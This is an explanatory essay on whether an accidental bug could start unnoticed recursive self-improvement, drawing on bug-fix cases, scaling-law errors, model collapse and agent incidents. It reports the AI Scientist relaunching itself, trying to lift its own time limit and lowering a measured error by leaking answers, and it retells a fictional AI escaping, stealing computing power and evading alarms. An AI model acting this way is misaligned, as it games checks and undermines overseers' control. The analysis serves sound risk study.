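# Could an accidental bug start recursive self-improvement in a learning system, and would anyone notice?

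## What does the argument claim, and who has made it?

Recursive self-improvement is a hypothetical process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system improves itself, and each improvement also makes it better at finding the next one. Most writing on the subject assumes that someone sets out to build such a system. A much smaller body of writing considers an accident in which a programming error, or the lucky repair of one, starts the process during a routine experiment, and the experimenters mistake the first step for noise. The best-known version is a plot device in a work of fiction, but the idea rests on claims that people can check about how engineers train AI systems and what they monitor during training.

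### Training runs and the code around them

A learning system is a program that gets its behaviour from data or rewards rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The term also covers the code that trains it. Its main part is usually a neural network, which consists of a long list of numbers (the weights) and a procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output.

A training run typically begins with random weights. The training code feeds the network a batch of examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces this error. It repeats this with the next batch, often many thousands of times over hours, days or months. In reinforcement learning, the network acts in a game or some other task, and a score called the reward replaces the error. Engineers monitor training mainly through the loss curve, a plot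 of the average error over the run.

The code around the network loads and shuffles the data, computes the error or reward, uses the result to change the weights, spreads the work over many processors, saves copies, runs tests and writes logs. People also choose settings in advance, such as the size of each weight change. A bug is an unintended fault in this code, the settings or the hardware.

A bug in an ordinary program often causes a crash or obvious nonsense, but a training program with a bug may keep learning, somewhat worse than it should, because the weights adjust around the fault. If a routine for multiplying matrices contains a mistake, the only symptom may be a disappointing accuracy score, and nobody knows what the score should have been. So a bug can hold performance down for a long time, and fixing it can suddenly make the system better without any new idea about AI.

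### Learning, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement

Ordinary learning changes a network's weights but not the procedure by which it learns. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) called processes of this type "weakly" self-improving in a mailing list message, *Re: Seed AI milestones*. His examples were human evolution and human culture, in which accumulated knowledge makes more knowledge easier to get but the brain stays the same. A "strongly" self-improving process also improves whatever does the improving.

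Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, makes similar distinctions for software. A computer virus that rewrites its own code to hide from scanners modifies itself without getting better. A program that tunes its own parameters against a fixed measure does get better, but after the easy gains its improvements become smaller and rarer. Recursive self-improvement requires that a system "gets better at getting better". By Yampolskiy's definition, buying more memory doesn't count, but engineering a faster type of memory would.

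Yampolskiy's example of a compiler shows that a self-improvement loop need not lead to an explosion. A program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster can be applied to its own source code. The first pass might speed it up by 20%, the second by 3%, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain. This is a self-improvement loop because each pass produces the version of the program that runs the next one. But the improvement stops because the compiler has only become faster at its work, not better at finding ways to speed up programs. When Yampolskiy wrote, he knew of no working software that met the stricter definition.

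### From Good's explosion to the missing insight

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the argument in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed every human at intellectual work could design better machines than humans can. Those machines would design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In Good's version, the explosion starts only after somebody has built the first such machine, so an accident plays little part in starting it.

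Two of Good's contemporaries came closer to the idea of an accidental start by writing about thresholds. Yampolskiy quotes John von Neumann, who said that when machines build other machines, the process degenerates below some critical size but can become explosive above it if properly arranged. Yampolskiy also quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who expected rapid evolution once programs had a genuine capacity to improve themselves, but said it was hard to tell how near that point was. Neither man predicted an accident, but if nobody can locate a threshold beforehand, somebody might cross it unintentionally.

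Yudkowsky supplied the vocabulary that later writers used. In *Re: seed AI* (1999), another mailing-list message, he claimed to have invented the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. His near-book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) focused on seed AI and treated as the default case a single system, designed for self-improvement, that becomes superintelligent very quickly. Writers now use "takeoff" for the rise from roughly human-level ability to far greater ability.

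The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the speed of takeoff in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6*, he treats the rate of improvement as the effort put into a system divided by its "recalcitrance", meaning how hard it is to improve. He suggests that recalcitrance could be very low for AI algorithms if researchers find one last key insight when nearly everything else is ready, and that this insight could then lead to a great deal of progress at once.

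A participant in the same discussion found this conceivable but unpersuasive, because late insights of that kind seem rare at large scale and one could tell the same story about any project, whether or not it involved intelligence. Another objection in that discussion is that developers will probably have used up the other supposedly easy improvements, such as more hardware or more text to learn from, on the way to human level. The accidental version of the argument avoids this second objection, though not the first, because developers can't use up an improvement they don't know exists.

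### The accidental version

The idea that recursive self-improvement might surprise the people who start it is older than the recent discussion of bugs. In *Technological Singularity*, a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) expected the triggering event to be a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers. He imagined them protesting afterwards that "We were just tweaking some parameters". His one reason was that if writing the software involves many false starts, success may come only after hardware has grown much more powerful than it needs to be, so the first program that works would have plenty of power to draw on. The rest is a single paragraph of speculation that doesn't explain what the parameters might be or why changing them would matter so much.

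Yudkowsky discussed the possibility at more length in 2001. His example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that searched for new rules of thumb, including rules for finding rules. Yudkowsky argued that Lenat took a real though tiny risk when he first switched it on, because nothing of the kind had existed before and nobody had shown that it couldn't start runaway self-improvement. He conceded that the worry looked absurd in hindsight, but it bothered him that, as far as he knew, nobody had considered the risk. He compared this with the Manhattan Project, whose physicists took seriously a remote chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and eventually wrote up the calculation that ruled it out.

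The comparison also exposes a weakness in the argument, because the physicists had equations to put their numbers into. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a later paper by Yudkowsky, quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who complained in 2010 of a "notable lack of models" of how an intelligence explosion could occur. Without a model, the fact that nobody has ruled it out is little reason for concern, since the same is true of many things, most of them harmless.

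Other parts of the 2001 work bear on accidents. Yudkowsky advised designers to assume, as a safety margin, that a self-modifying system without general intelligence could begin an open-ended build-up of complexity. He considered a commercial project that suddenly finds itself in the middle of a takeoff, and argued that when takeoff becomes possible depends on computing power and the system's skill at rewriting its code, not on how much safety work anyone has done. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, his default picture of takeoff is an AI built by researchers with shallow insight, which improves itself haphazardly at first. This is careless, but the researchers are still trying to build a powerful AI.

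The fullest account of the accident itself is fictional. In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a 2022 story by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, a reviewer asks a researcher at an invented company to add error bars to a paper. The researcher starts another run of HQU, an automated search that evolves learning programs and gives more computing power to the ones that score well, and goes out in San Francisco while it runs.

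During the run, the search makes a slightly better choice than usual, and the gains begin to compound. Gwern offers several possible causes without choosing one. The search may have found the equivalent of one added line with a "magic constant", or fixed an invisible error in how the system stores memories. A processor core may have failed during a security check and given the program too many resources. Or perhaps the search rediscovered an old design that humans had dropped too early. At three in the morning, the program suddenly masters a whole class of tasks while nobody is watching the logs. Anyone watching would have seen only a small bump in the charts, though this claim depends on how training records average over many tasks. The program then breaks out through a badly written website, buys and steals computing power, and within days trains a far stronger successor.

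The story is labelled as fiction, and it illustrates the claim without supporting it, because an author can give a lucky change any consequences the plot needs. Gwern's stated aim was to help readers imagine a fast takeoff from known effects in machine learning. The story does that well, since many of its details echo real research. It also shows that a lucky line of code would not have been enough on its own, because many other things have to go wrong. The run has live access to the internet, the alarms that should catch a program copying itself out do not go off, and there is no auditor to question one oddly long episode with a score of zero.

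The same writer has also argued the underlying point outside fiction, in online discussion. He starts from the saying "neural nets want to work", known as Karpathy's law after the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. If networks learn despite serious faults, a capability may in some sense already be present but crippled by a bug, and a one-line fix can produce a sudden jump. He adds that what a network has learned is stored in its weights, while the program that trains it can be a few hundred lines long, and that several famous advances came down to adding one to three lines. On this view, a system could be 99.9% of the way to general intelligence but have no practical use, so there would be no warning before the last small fix.

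That last step has held up only in part. He made it when the natural example was Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and he thought such models might be almost worthless for everyday software maintenance yet valuable for rewriting a core learning algorithm. Partly capable systems turned out to be very useful. Anthropic, another AI company, reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. But he had also predicted that human review would limit the gains, and Anthropic named the time people spend on review as its new bottleneck. This doesn't refute the claim about one-line fixes, but it makes a world without any warning signs look less likely than it did, because people could watch these systems get better at programming for years.

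The accidental version seems to have no canonical source. It appears in a paragraph by Vinge, some passages by Yudkowsky, online comments and a short story, none of which states it as an argument with premises. Formal and policy writing deals mostly with the deliberate version. For instance, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, list "intelligence recursion" among the ways of losing control of AI, but the problem they describe is how to steer a population of rapidly evolving AIs. That is a problem for people who know the recursion is under way.

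### Four premises

Put together from these pieces, the argument runs as follows.

1. A small change to the code, the settings or the hardware can release a large gain in capability.
2. Such a change can happen without anyone intending it.
3. The gain then feeds on itself: the improved system produces further improvements, and these do not peter out.
4. The start escapes notice until it is too late to stop the process.

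All four conditions have to hold in the same system at the same time. Plenty of harmless software satisfies three of them. If someone accidentally deletes a stray line and a database then runs ten times faster, it meets the first two conditions, and if nobody reads the timings, it also meets the part of the fourth about going unnoticed. This doesn't start recursive self-improvement, because running faster doesn't make the database write a better version of itself.

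The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, which requires more than the existence of feedback. *Superintelligence 6* illustrates this with a calculation. Suppose Google made its search engine 10% faster to use. If its own staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company would save about 0.05% of its working time and make its next improvement about 1.0005 times as fast. The better product does help to build the next one, but the effect is far too small to notice. Growth models are needed to distinguish this kind of loop from one that accelerates.

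There is also some tension between the premises. A larger first gain would do more to drive the loop, but people would be more likely to notice it. Gwern's answer is a gain that is large on one class of tasks but small when averaged over all of them. What counts as "too late" in the fourth premise also depends on the speed of the third. If a loop takes a year to become dangerous, checking the results weekly may be enough, but in the story it takes a night.

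### Three different accidents

People who discuss the subject often run together three events that have little in common except that each would come as a surprise.

The simplest case is a repair. A person or an automated process removes a bug that has been limiting a system, and the system can then use capability it already had. Karpathy's law is about this case. Performance jumps, but the improvement may well stop there. For example, a chess program might play far better once its memory works properly, but it still doesn't design chess programs.

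A bug can also connect a system's output to whatever determines the system's next version. For example, a wrong file path might put a model's own answers into the folder that supplies the next round of training data, creating a loop that nobody planned. The loop wouldn't necessarily improve the model, which might just as well get worse with every round. The engineers may have no idea that there is anything to watch.

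Engineers may instead build a loop on purpose, expect it to stall as earlier ones did, and find that it crosses a threshold. Everyone involved knows the loop exists, so only the outcome is a surprise. Eurisko fits this case because Lenat meant it to work on its own rules. Yudkowsky's commercial project fits too, and so, probably, do Vinge's researchers adjusting parameters, although Vinge says too little about them to be sure.

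Gwern's story is also mainly about a crossed threshold, though it is known as a tale about a bug. HQU's makers designed it to improve learning programs by varying them, keeping the better ones and giving those more computing power, and the researcher started it knowingly. Two of the possible lucky steps involve bugs, the repaired memory error and the faulty processor core, so a bug can push a deliberate loop over its threshold. Without the search around it, the same memory fix would have given the researcher only a slightly better program.

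The difference affects both what counts as evidence and the chances of noticing. A documented case in which one corrected line doubled a system's score supports the possibility of repairs, but it is almost no evidence about whether a loop can form by mistake. A team that runs a self-improving search at least knows which system to watch, while a team whose file path is wrong believes it is running an ordinary training job.

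## Can one small change to the code produce a large gain in capability?

Repairs are the easiest part of the argument to check, because people who find a bug in a training program often publish the scores from before and after the fix. These reports show that small bugs have hidden real gains, sometimes for years. Most of the gains are modest, partly because neural networks can tolerate faults.

### Why a faulty network still works

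Around 1962, the engineer Bernard Widrow and his colleagues rushed to finish Madaline I, an early neural network made of physical circuits, the night before a technical meeting. It sorted complex patterns successfully the next day. They later found that about a quarter of the circuitry was defective, with short circuits, bad solder joints and parts connected backwards. Widrow concluded that the machine could adapt around its flaws but lost some capacity in doing so. *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024) reprints his account along with several similar stories.

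The same thing happens in software, because training reduces the error at the output regardless of where it comes from. If one part of the network delivers a distorted signal, training adjusts the other weights to compensate.

In an example Karpathy gave in 2019, a programmer adds mirror images to a set of training pictures but forgets to mirror the labels, so every label involving left or right is wrong for half the pictures. The network can learn to recognise mirrored pictures, some of them by their backwards lettering, and reverse its answers for those. This useless skill takes up part of its capacity, so it scores slightly lower.

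Some faults cannot be offset by any amount of adjustment. *Llm.🔥*, a programmer's account of writing a training program for two brands of graphics chip, describes a memory error that made the program read zeros wherever it should have read data. The error was in attention, the step in which a language model calculates how much each earlier word matters to the current one. Every word got equal weight, and the model learned nothing, although the program never crashed and its output had a valid form.

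A bug can go unnoticed for a long time when the network has compensated for most of the lost performance, but fixing it then recovers only the rest. Fixing a bug that ruins performance can recover much more, which is why people usually look for such bugs.

The exception is work where nobody knows what score to expect. Liu quotes OpenAI researchers who in 2018 were training an agent to explore a video game. They saw significant improvements every time they fixed a bug, and getting small details right made the difference between an agent that never left the first room and one that could finish the first level. One bug accidentally filled an array with zeros, and they caught it only because a plot looked suspiciously periodic. An agent stuck in the first room looks like the result of a bad idea, so a team could easily have abandoned the method without suspecting the code.

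### A one-line bug in a homework assignment

Liu describes how a single line of code held back a program he trained for a Berkeley course in 2022. Students had to train a simulated runner called Half Cheetah, and an automatic grader required an average distance above 300. His program learned, but its score jumped around between 250 and 300. After repeatedly failing to find the error, he passed by trying different random starting points and submitting the best results. After the deadline, the professor announced a one-line bug in the code he had given the class. With the correction, the score rose smoothly to 350.

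The line controlled the order in which the program reused its experience. An agent of this type stores what happened at each moment in a memory called a replay buffer, and trains on batches drawn from it. Successive moments are nearly identical, so if the program takes them in order, each batch pulls the weights towards whatever the runner was doing in that stretch. Random draws mix old and new moments, so the pulls average out. The faulty version still learned because the information was useful even in a bad order. Fixing the line raised the score by between 17% and 40%, depending on which of Liu's earlier scores is used as the baseline.

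R2D2, a game-playing agent from the AI company DeepMind, is a common example in discussions of hidden capability, and it also depends on how a program reuses stored experience. Its network has an internal state that carries information from one frame of the game to the next. When training restarts from the middle of an old game, the simplest choice is to set that state to zero, but then the network trains with a blank memory in situations where it would normally remember something. R2D2 instead stores the state with the frames and runs the network through some of them to refresh the state before learning from the ones that follow. This takes little code, but it was more a design improvement than a bug fix. R2D2 also differed from earlier agents in other ways, so its overall scores don't show how much the stored state contributed.

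### Two years of badly proportioned models

A much more expensive mistake concerned how engineers choose the number of weights in a language model and the amount of text before training begins. The computation required is roughly six times the product of these two numbers, so on a fixed computing budget a larger model has to train on less text.

In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for this choice. If C is the computing budget, the best number of weights grows in proportion to C<sup>0.73</sup> and the best amount of text in proportion to C<sup>0.27</sup>. In March 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow in proportion to C<sup>0.50</sup>, a result known as the Chinchilla scaling law. For a hundred times the budget, Kaplan's rule gives a network about 29 times as large and about 3.5 times as much text, while Hoffmann's gives ten times as much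 of each. In the 26 months between the two results, developers put more of their budgets into size and less into text. Pearce and Song (2024) point out in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* that this wasted vast amounts of computing.

Pearce and Song attribute most of the disagreement to how Kaplan's team counted weights. The team left out the embedding, a table of weights that turns each word or piece of a word into numbers. Leaving it out hardly matters in a large model, but in a model with about 10 million other weights, the table makes up half of the total. Kaplan's team worked with models ranging from 768 weights to 1.5 billion.

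To test the explanation, Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's formula to predict results for 20 models of Kaplan's sizes, leaving out the embedding as Kaplan had. The exponent came out between 0.74 and 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five very small models. The exponent for these was 0.49 when they counted all the weights and 0.74 when they left out the embedding.

According to Pearce and Song, Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's study in a large set of experiments and also attributed most of the error to the counting. They attributed smaller shares to an initial warm-up phase that was too long for small models and to settings that Kaplan's team hadn't fully tuned. Hoffmann's team had suspected the schedule by which the training code shrinks its weight changes over a run, but when Pearce and Song tested this, the exponent moved slightly in the wrong direction. The corrected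 rule isn't final either, as *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that roughly halves Chinchilla's prediction error within the tested range on one large dataset.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that correcting the mistake, by replacing Kaplan's proportions with Hoffmann's, gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.7 at 2023 budgets. This means that the old proportions required about 3.7 times as much computing to reach the same result. The estimate assumes that developers had followed Kaplan's rule, and for many models nobody outside the companies knows whether they did.

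Their calculation also shows why the error lasted. The two rules are about equally efficient at the model sizes Kaplan's team tested and diverge only at larger sizes. A developer who compared them on a small model would have seen little reason to switch, even though switching only means entering two different numbers.

### Rounding errors in reinforcement learning

A case from 2025 involves the format a computer uses to store numbers. Developers often train language models further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program scores them, and the training code makes the wording of good answers more likely. For speed, one program runs the model to write the answers and another calculates the changes to its weights. Both programs use the same weights, so they should assign the same probability to every word, but they round numbers differently. As a result, the training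 code updates a slightly different model from the one that wrote the answers.

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the mismatch to a popular number format called BF16. It uses 16 bits per number and devotes many of them to range, which helps in the first stage of training, when a model learns from ordinary text. The older FP16 format also has 16 bits but uses more of them for precision. The next number above 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and about 1.0010 in FP16. Rounding differences build up over a long answer, and switching to FP16, which takes a few lines of code, made the mismatch between the two programs about 24 times smaller.

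For their main test, Qi and colleagues chose 1,460 mathematics problems that a small model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound training method should bring the model close to 100% on them. A standard method with BF16 peaked at 73% in one software package and 84% in another before its performance collapsed. The best workaround that kept BF16 reached 95%, and FP16 reached 99%. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the workaround scored 34% and FP16 scored 39%. Switching to FP16 also helped with larger models and other model families. With FP16, the competing training algorithms performed almost identically, which suggests that much of the apparent difference between them came from how well they tolerated rounding errors.

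This is a weaker example of hidden capability than it first appears. Before the extra training, the model scored about the same on AIME in both formats, 29.9% in BF16 and 30.9% in FP16. The switch allowed training to continue, and that training added an ability the model didn't already have. For a single fix to produce an immediate jump, Gwern's argument about a crippled capability requires the fix to release an existing ability.

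### Oversights in well-tuned code

In March 2026, Karpathy set an AI coding agent to improve the training program of a small language model, in a project he called autoresearch. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes how the agent could edit the program, run each experiment for a fixed time, and check one measure of success. Over two days it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Together, these changes cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. The website AI Productivity reports that the time to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

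Some of the 20 changes corrected plain oversights. The attention step lacked a multiplier to sharpen it, so the model spread its attention too thinly over the text. Another group of weights needed regularisation, which discourages extreme values. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that Karpathy called the improvements real but not novel research. When some critics told him that automated tuning of this kind had existed for years, he replied that the older methods were far weaker because they couldn't write arbitrary code or learn from earlier experiments. For the question of hidden gains, the novelty of the method matters less than the presence of these oversights in a program of only 630 lines by a well-known expert.

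The gains from the agent's changes were also small. Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), the project that includes this training program, lists its fastest training times. Just before the agent's work, switching to a different collection of training text had cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, a larger reduction than all 20 of the agent's changes produced together.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train another small language model to a fixed level as fast as possible on fixed hardware, provides a longer history. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, classified all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43, a factor of 31. Shallow or moderately difficult ideas, such as updating a library or adjusting a setting, account for a factor of about 21. Small changes can therefore add up to a large gain, but the overall speedup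 took 36 contributors almost two years, and the average record improved on the previous one by less than 5%.

The contest also produced a bug of the kind the argument depends on. The compiled program ignored a setting called window_size without any warning. Dozens of competitors were reading the code closely, but people missed the bug for months, until an AI system named Station found it. Contestants were also still finding other improvements. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the best time stayed near three minutes for the first half of 2025, after heavy optimisation, and then dropped by another fifth.

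### The gains on one scale

Most of these cases can be roughly converted into compute-equivalent gain, because saving an hour on the same hardware saves computing. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing budgets of notable models grow by a factor of 4.1 a year. The last column of the table uses this rate to show how long ordinary budget growth would take to deliver each gain.

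| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Equivalent budget growth |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty edits found by autoresearch (AI Productivity) | 1.12 | 1 month |
| Adopting a ready-made attention library in the speedrun (METR) | about 1.3 | 2 months |
| Different training text (*nanochat*) | 1.37 | 3 months |
| Most single changes to a modern network (Gundlach and colleagues) | under 2 | under 6 months |
| Kaplan's proportions to Hoffmann's, at 2023 budgets (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3.7 | 11 months |
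| LSTM to transformer, at 2023 budgets (Gundlach and colleagues) | 352 | about 4 years |

The last row is included for contrast. The LSTM is an older network design that processes text one word at a time, and the transformer is the design behind current language models. Switching from one to the other means replacing the whole network, which nobody does by accident. The figure is also extrapolated from small experiments.

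Gains from different improvements also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured several improvements separately, and multiplying the results predicted a total factor of 21.7, but applying the improvements together gave a factor of 7.9. A system that already has most of the known improvements may therefore gain less from the next repair than tests of that repair alone suggest.

The replay bug and the number format are missing from the table because nobody measured how much extra computing the faulty versions would have needed to catch up. A training run that collapses might never catch up, however much computing it gets. Measuring faults by extra computing works well when they slow learning but badly when they stop it, so the table may leave out the cases most favourable to the argument.

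### The gradualist objection

Many researchers doubt on more general grounds that one small change could matter much. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises a debate between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano thinks a gradual takeoff is more likely, though he gives a fast one about a one-in-three chance. He argues that whoever can build an impressive system could probably have built a slightly worse but already valuable one a little earlier. Powerful systems should therefore have visible predecessors.

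Christiano also argues that AI companies care a great deal about how useful their products are, so if a trivial change could make a product ten times better, somebody would already have made it. Human evolution comes up in the debate as a possible counterexample, because chimpanzees and humans are close relatives, yet only humans build power stations, so a small change seems to have had enormous results. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for technology or science, so easy improvements in those skills could go unused for a long time. AI developers select directly for useful skills, so they would find such improvements as they went along.

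Another reason to expect gradual progress is that teams usually try an idea on a small model and give it more resources only if it works, so even a brilliant idea produces only a modest improvement at first. Christiano similarly thinks that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it.

Yudkowsky replies that progress can be smooth on some underlying measure and still have sudden effects. The summary illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, while going from 66 to 200 changes everything, although the rate of progress is the same. Yudkowsky adds that some inventions had no useful weaker version. For example, the Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that flew at all, rather than enlarging one that almost flew.

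This could apply to bugs. Suppose a task needs ten steps in a row, and a system does nine of them correctly 99% of the time but the tenth only 1% of the time, because of a bug. It completes the whole task in fewer than 1% of attempts. Fixing the bug so that the tenth step also works 99% of the time raises the success rate to about 90%. For a gain this large, all the other parts must already work, and nothing else can compensate for the broken one. People must also have failed to notice which step was failing.

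### Which side do the cases favour?

The evidence goes against the gradualists' claim that easy gains get picked up quickly. Companies misdirected their budgets by following Kaplan's rule, even though they had every incentive to check it. The ignored setting in the speedrun remained through months of competition, and Karpathy's oversights were in code he had already tuned. Small-scale tests don't reliably catch such mistakes either, since they would have missed the Kaplan error.

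AI agents now do part of this search, so simple oversights should be found sooner. The company Prime Intellect had agents work on a version of the speedrun and found that they were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but relied on human records for new ideas. Its later comparison, *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, covered 153 unsupervised runs with 18 models. The best run took 2,726 training steps, about 7% fewer than the 2,920 needed by the second-best model.

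The gradualists' case is much stronger on the size of the gains. No small change in the table is worth a full year of ordinary budget growth. The largest gains that Gundlach and colleagues found also depend on scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was a factor of 7.9 at a modest level of performance and 29 at a more demanding one. A lucky change in a small experiment would therefore produce only the small-scale part of such a gain. The rest would require a much larger budget, which somebody would normally have to approve.

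The OpenAI exploration agent comes closest to Yudkowsky's picture. Its task required a long series of correct actions, and a few details determined whether the agent finished a level or made no progress. But this was one game, and the fixes came one after another during deliberate work on the method. The result shows that a repair can take a system from failure to success on a narrow task, not that the same could happen to general ability, which consists of many skills that don't all depend on one faulty part.

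These cases are a selected sample. People tell stories about the one-line fix that worked and forget the hundreds of edits that did nothing, and METR warns of the same bias in the speedrun, where failed ideas leave no record. For autoresearch, Karpathy did report the number of attempts. Only 20 of 700 experiments, fewer than 3%, produced an improvement, even though an agent had chosen the changes because they might help. A random mistake should help even less often. The sample also leaves out bugs that nobody has found, however much fixing them would improve capability. The known cases show that a gain of some tens of per cent from a small repair is quite ordinary and that a fourfold gain is possible, but they can't set an upper limit.

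## How could a self-improvement loop form without anyone intending it?

Fixing a bug improves a system once. To start a loop, the system's output also has to reach something that shapes its next version, such as its training data, its code or its share of the available computing power. Engineers normally keep the output separate from these inputs, often more for convenience than for safety, and an ordinary mistake can connect them. People have documented several accidental loops of this sort. In each, something repeated or spread, but the system did not get better at improving itself.

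### Model output in the training data

Language models normally train on text written by people, and their answers go to users. Those answers become training data only if someone copies them into it. This could happen by mistake, through a wrong file path or a fresh collection of web pages, many of which models now write. Developers also deliberately train new models partly on selected output from older ones, and they may not know everything the new models pick up from it.

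OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that spread this way. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI traced this to ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which it had trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, answers that mentioned the creatures earned a higher reward than answers to the same problem that didn't. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest.

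Only answers in the Nerdy personality earned the reward, but during training mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. OpenAI attributes the spread to a feedback loop. Some rewarded answers mention goblins, so the model mentions them more often. Some of the model's training outputs then become fine-tuning data (examples that a model learns to imitate), and a model trained on them mentions goblins even more readily. OpenAI found many goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality but still mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 did.

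OpenAI gives no figure for how much of the increase came through the reused examples and how much came directly from the reward. Either way, a verbal habit passed from one model to the next, but mentioning goblins doesn't help a model produce better training data.

### Why a closed loop usually gets worse

A model that learns only from its own output normally deteriorates. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text written by the previous one, and the quality fell over the generations, an effect they called model collapse.

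A bell curve can stand in for the model to show why this happens. Each round draws M numbers from the current curve and fits a new curve to them by the standard method. On average, this multiplies the variance, a measure of the curve's spread, by 1 − 1/M. With 100 numbers per round, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500. Rare values disappear first, because a small sample usually misses them and the next round uses only that sample. In a language model, a rare value might be an unusual word or an obscure fact.

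Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, found that quality fell when each model's output replaced the earlier data, but the models did not collapse when the new output was added to the original human data. In a simple linear model that they solved exactly, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if the data is replaced, but never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first generation's error if the data accumulates.

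A misdirected file would probably cause the milder kind of loop, because the model's answers would be mixed into a large store of human text. The human text would protect the model from collapse but wouldn't make it improve. Improvement requires something that selects answers better than the model's average for the next version to learn from.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero had such a test. It trained only on games it played against itself. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which David Silver of DeepMind says that, over 40 days of training, the program rediscovered the standard corner openings that people had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. This worked because the rules of Go determine who won each game and the program couldn't change the rules. But getting better at Go did not improve AlphaGo Zero's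 training method, which stayed as its designers had written it.

For this route to start recursive self-improvement, a bug would have to supply a good filter as well as a connection. This could conceivably happen. For example, a company might keep a folder of programs that its model wrote and that passed automatic tests, and someone might add that folder to the training data by mistake. The next model would probably write somewhat better programs, but it would still need some way to use that skill on its own training.

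### An agent that can edit what runs it

An agent is a model connected to tools that let it run commands and edit files. Normally a separate program starts the agent, sets its limits and records its results, and the agent has permission to change only the files for its task. This separation fails if someone gives the agent's account too many permissions or leaves the start-up script in the folder where the agent works.

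The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, had little protection of this kind. It used language models to generate ideas for machine-learning experiments, edit and run the code, and write papers about the results. According to *The AI Scientist* (2024), the paper that introduced it, the system once wrote a command into its experiment file that launched it again, and the number of running processes grew out of control until people stepped in. In another run, it saved a copy of the model after every training step and used nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments ran over their time limit, it sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster.

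The causes were probably mundane. Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* quotes Jimmy Koppel, who looked into the time-limit case and found that the editing tool showed the model an error message and asked for a fix. When the error was about running out of time, removing the limit was an obvious fix. The relaunch may have been a misunderstanding. The prompt mentioned a command that would run after every change, and the model could have read this as a request to add the command.

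The accident is easier to believe because the loop needed no plan or motive. But the relaunch only produced more processes, none of them better at research than the one that started it. If every process starts one more and keeps running, there would be about a million after 20 rounds, though the machine would fail long before then.

The same lack of restrictions also led to an unplanned repair. The developers had forgotten to create a folder for the results of one type of experiment, and in every run that produced a paper, the system had found and fixed the error. This is a small real example of an automated process removing a bug that nobody had told it about, although the fix only allowed it to save its files.

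*EURISKO* (1983) describes a deliberate attempt to have a program rewrite itself. Lenat stored the program's control procedure in a form it could edit, so that it could make meaningful changes to its own operation, but these edits "always resulted in bugs". Eurisko did better with small changes. It found that a fast equality test could sometimes replace a slower one, and made the substitution in parts of its own code. Most such changes were useless or harmful, but a few were improvements. Lenat concluded that a large program is so finely balanced that a random change will probably break it.

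Current models write far better code than Eurisko did, so the "always" is out of date. But editing the program that runs an agent has limited effects. A good edit might give the agent more time or a larger memory, but its skill at editing comes mostly from its weights, which change only when somebody trains a new model. For a loop to form, the bug would have to give the agent access to a training job, and the resulting model would have to replace the agent that made the edits.

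The loop would also need a test that rejects bad edits and that the agent can't fool. In some of its language-model experiments, the AI Scientist let the network get information from the words it was supposed to predict. This lowered the measured error without making the network any better. An automatic process that kept any change that lowered the error would have kept these too.

### A search that gives its winners more resources

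In an automated search like HQU in Gwern's story, the candidate programs normally can't interfere with how they are scored or how computing power is allocated. They could if a programmer stored the scores in memory that the candidates can write to, or let the candidates supply some of the information used to score them.

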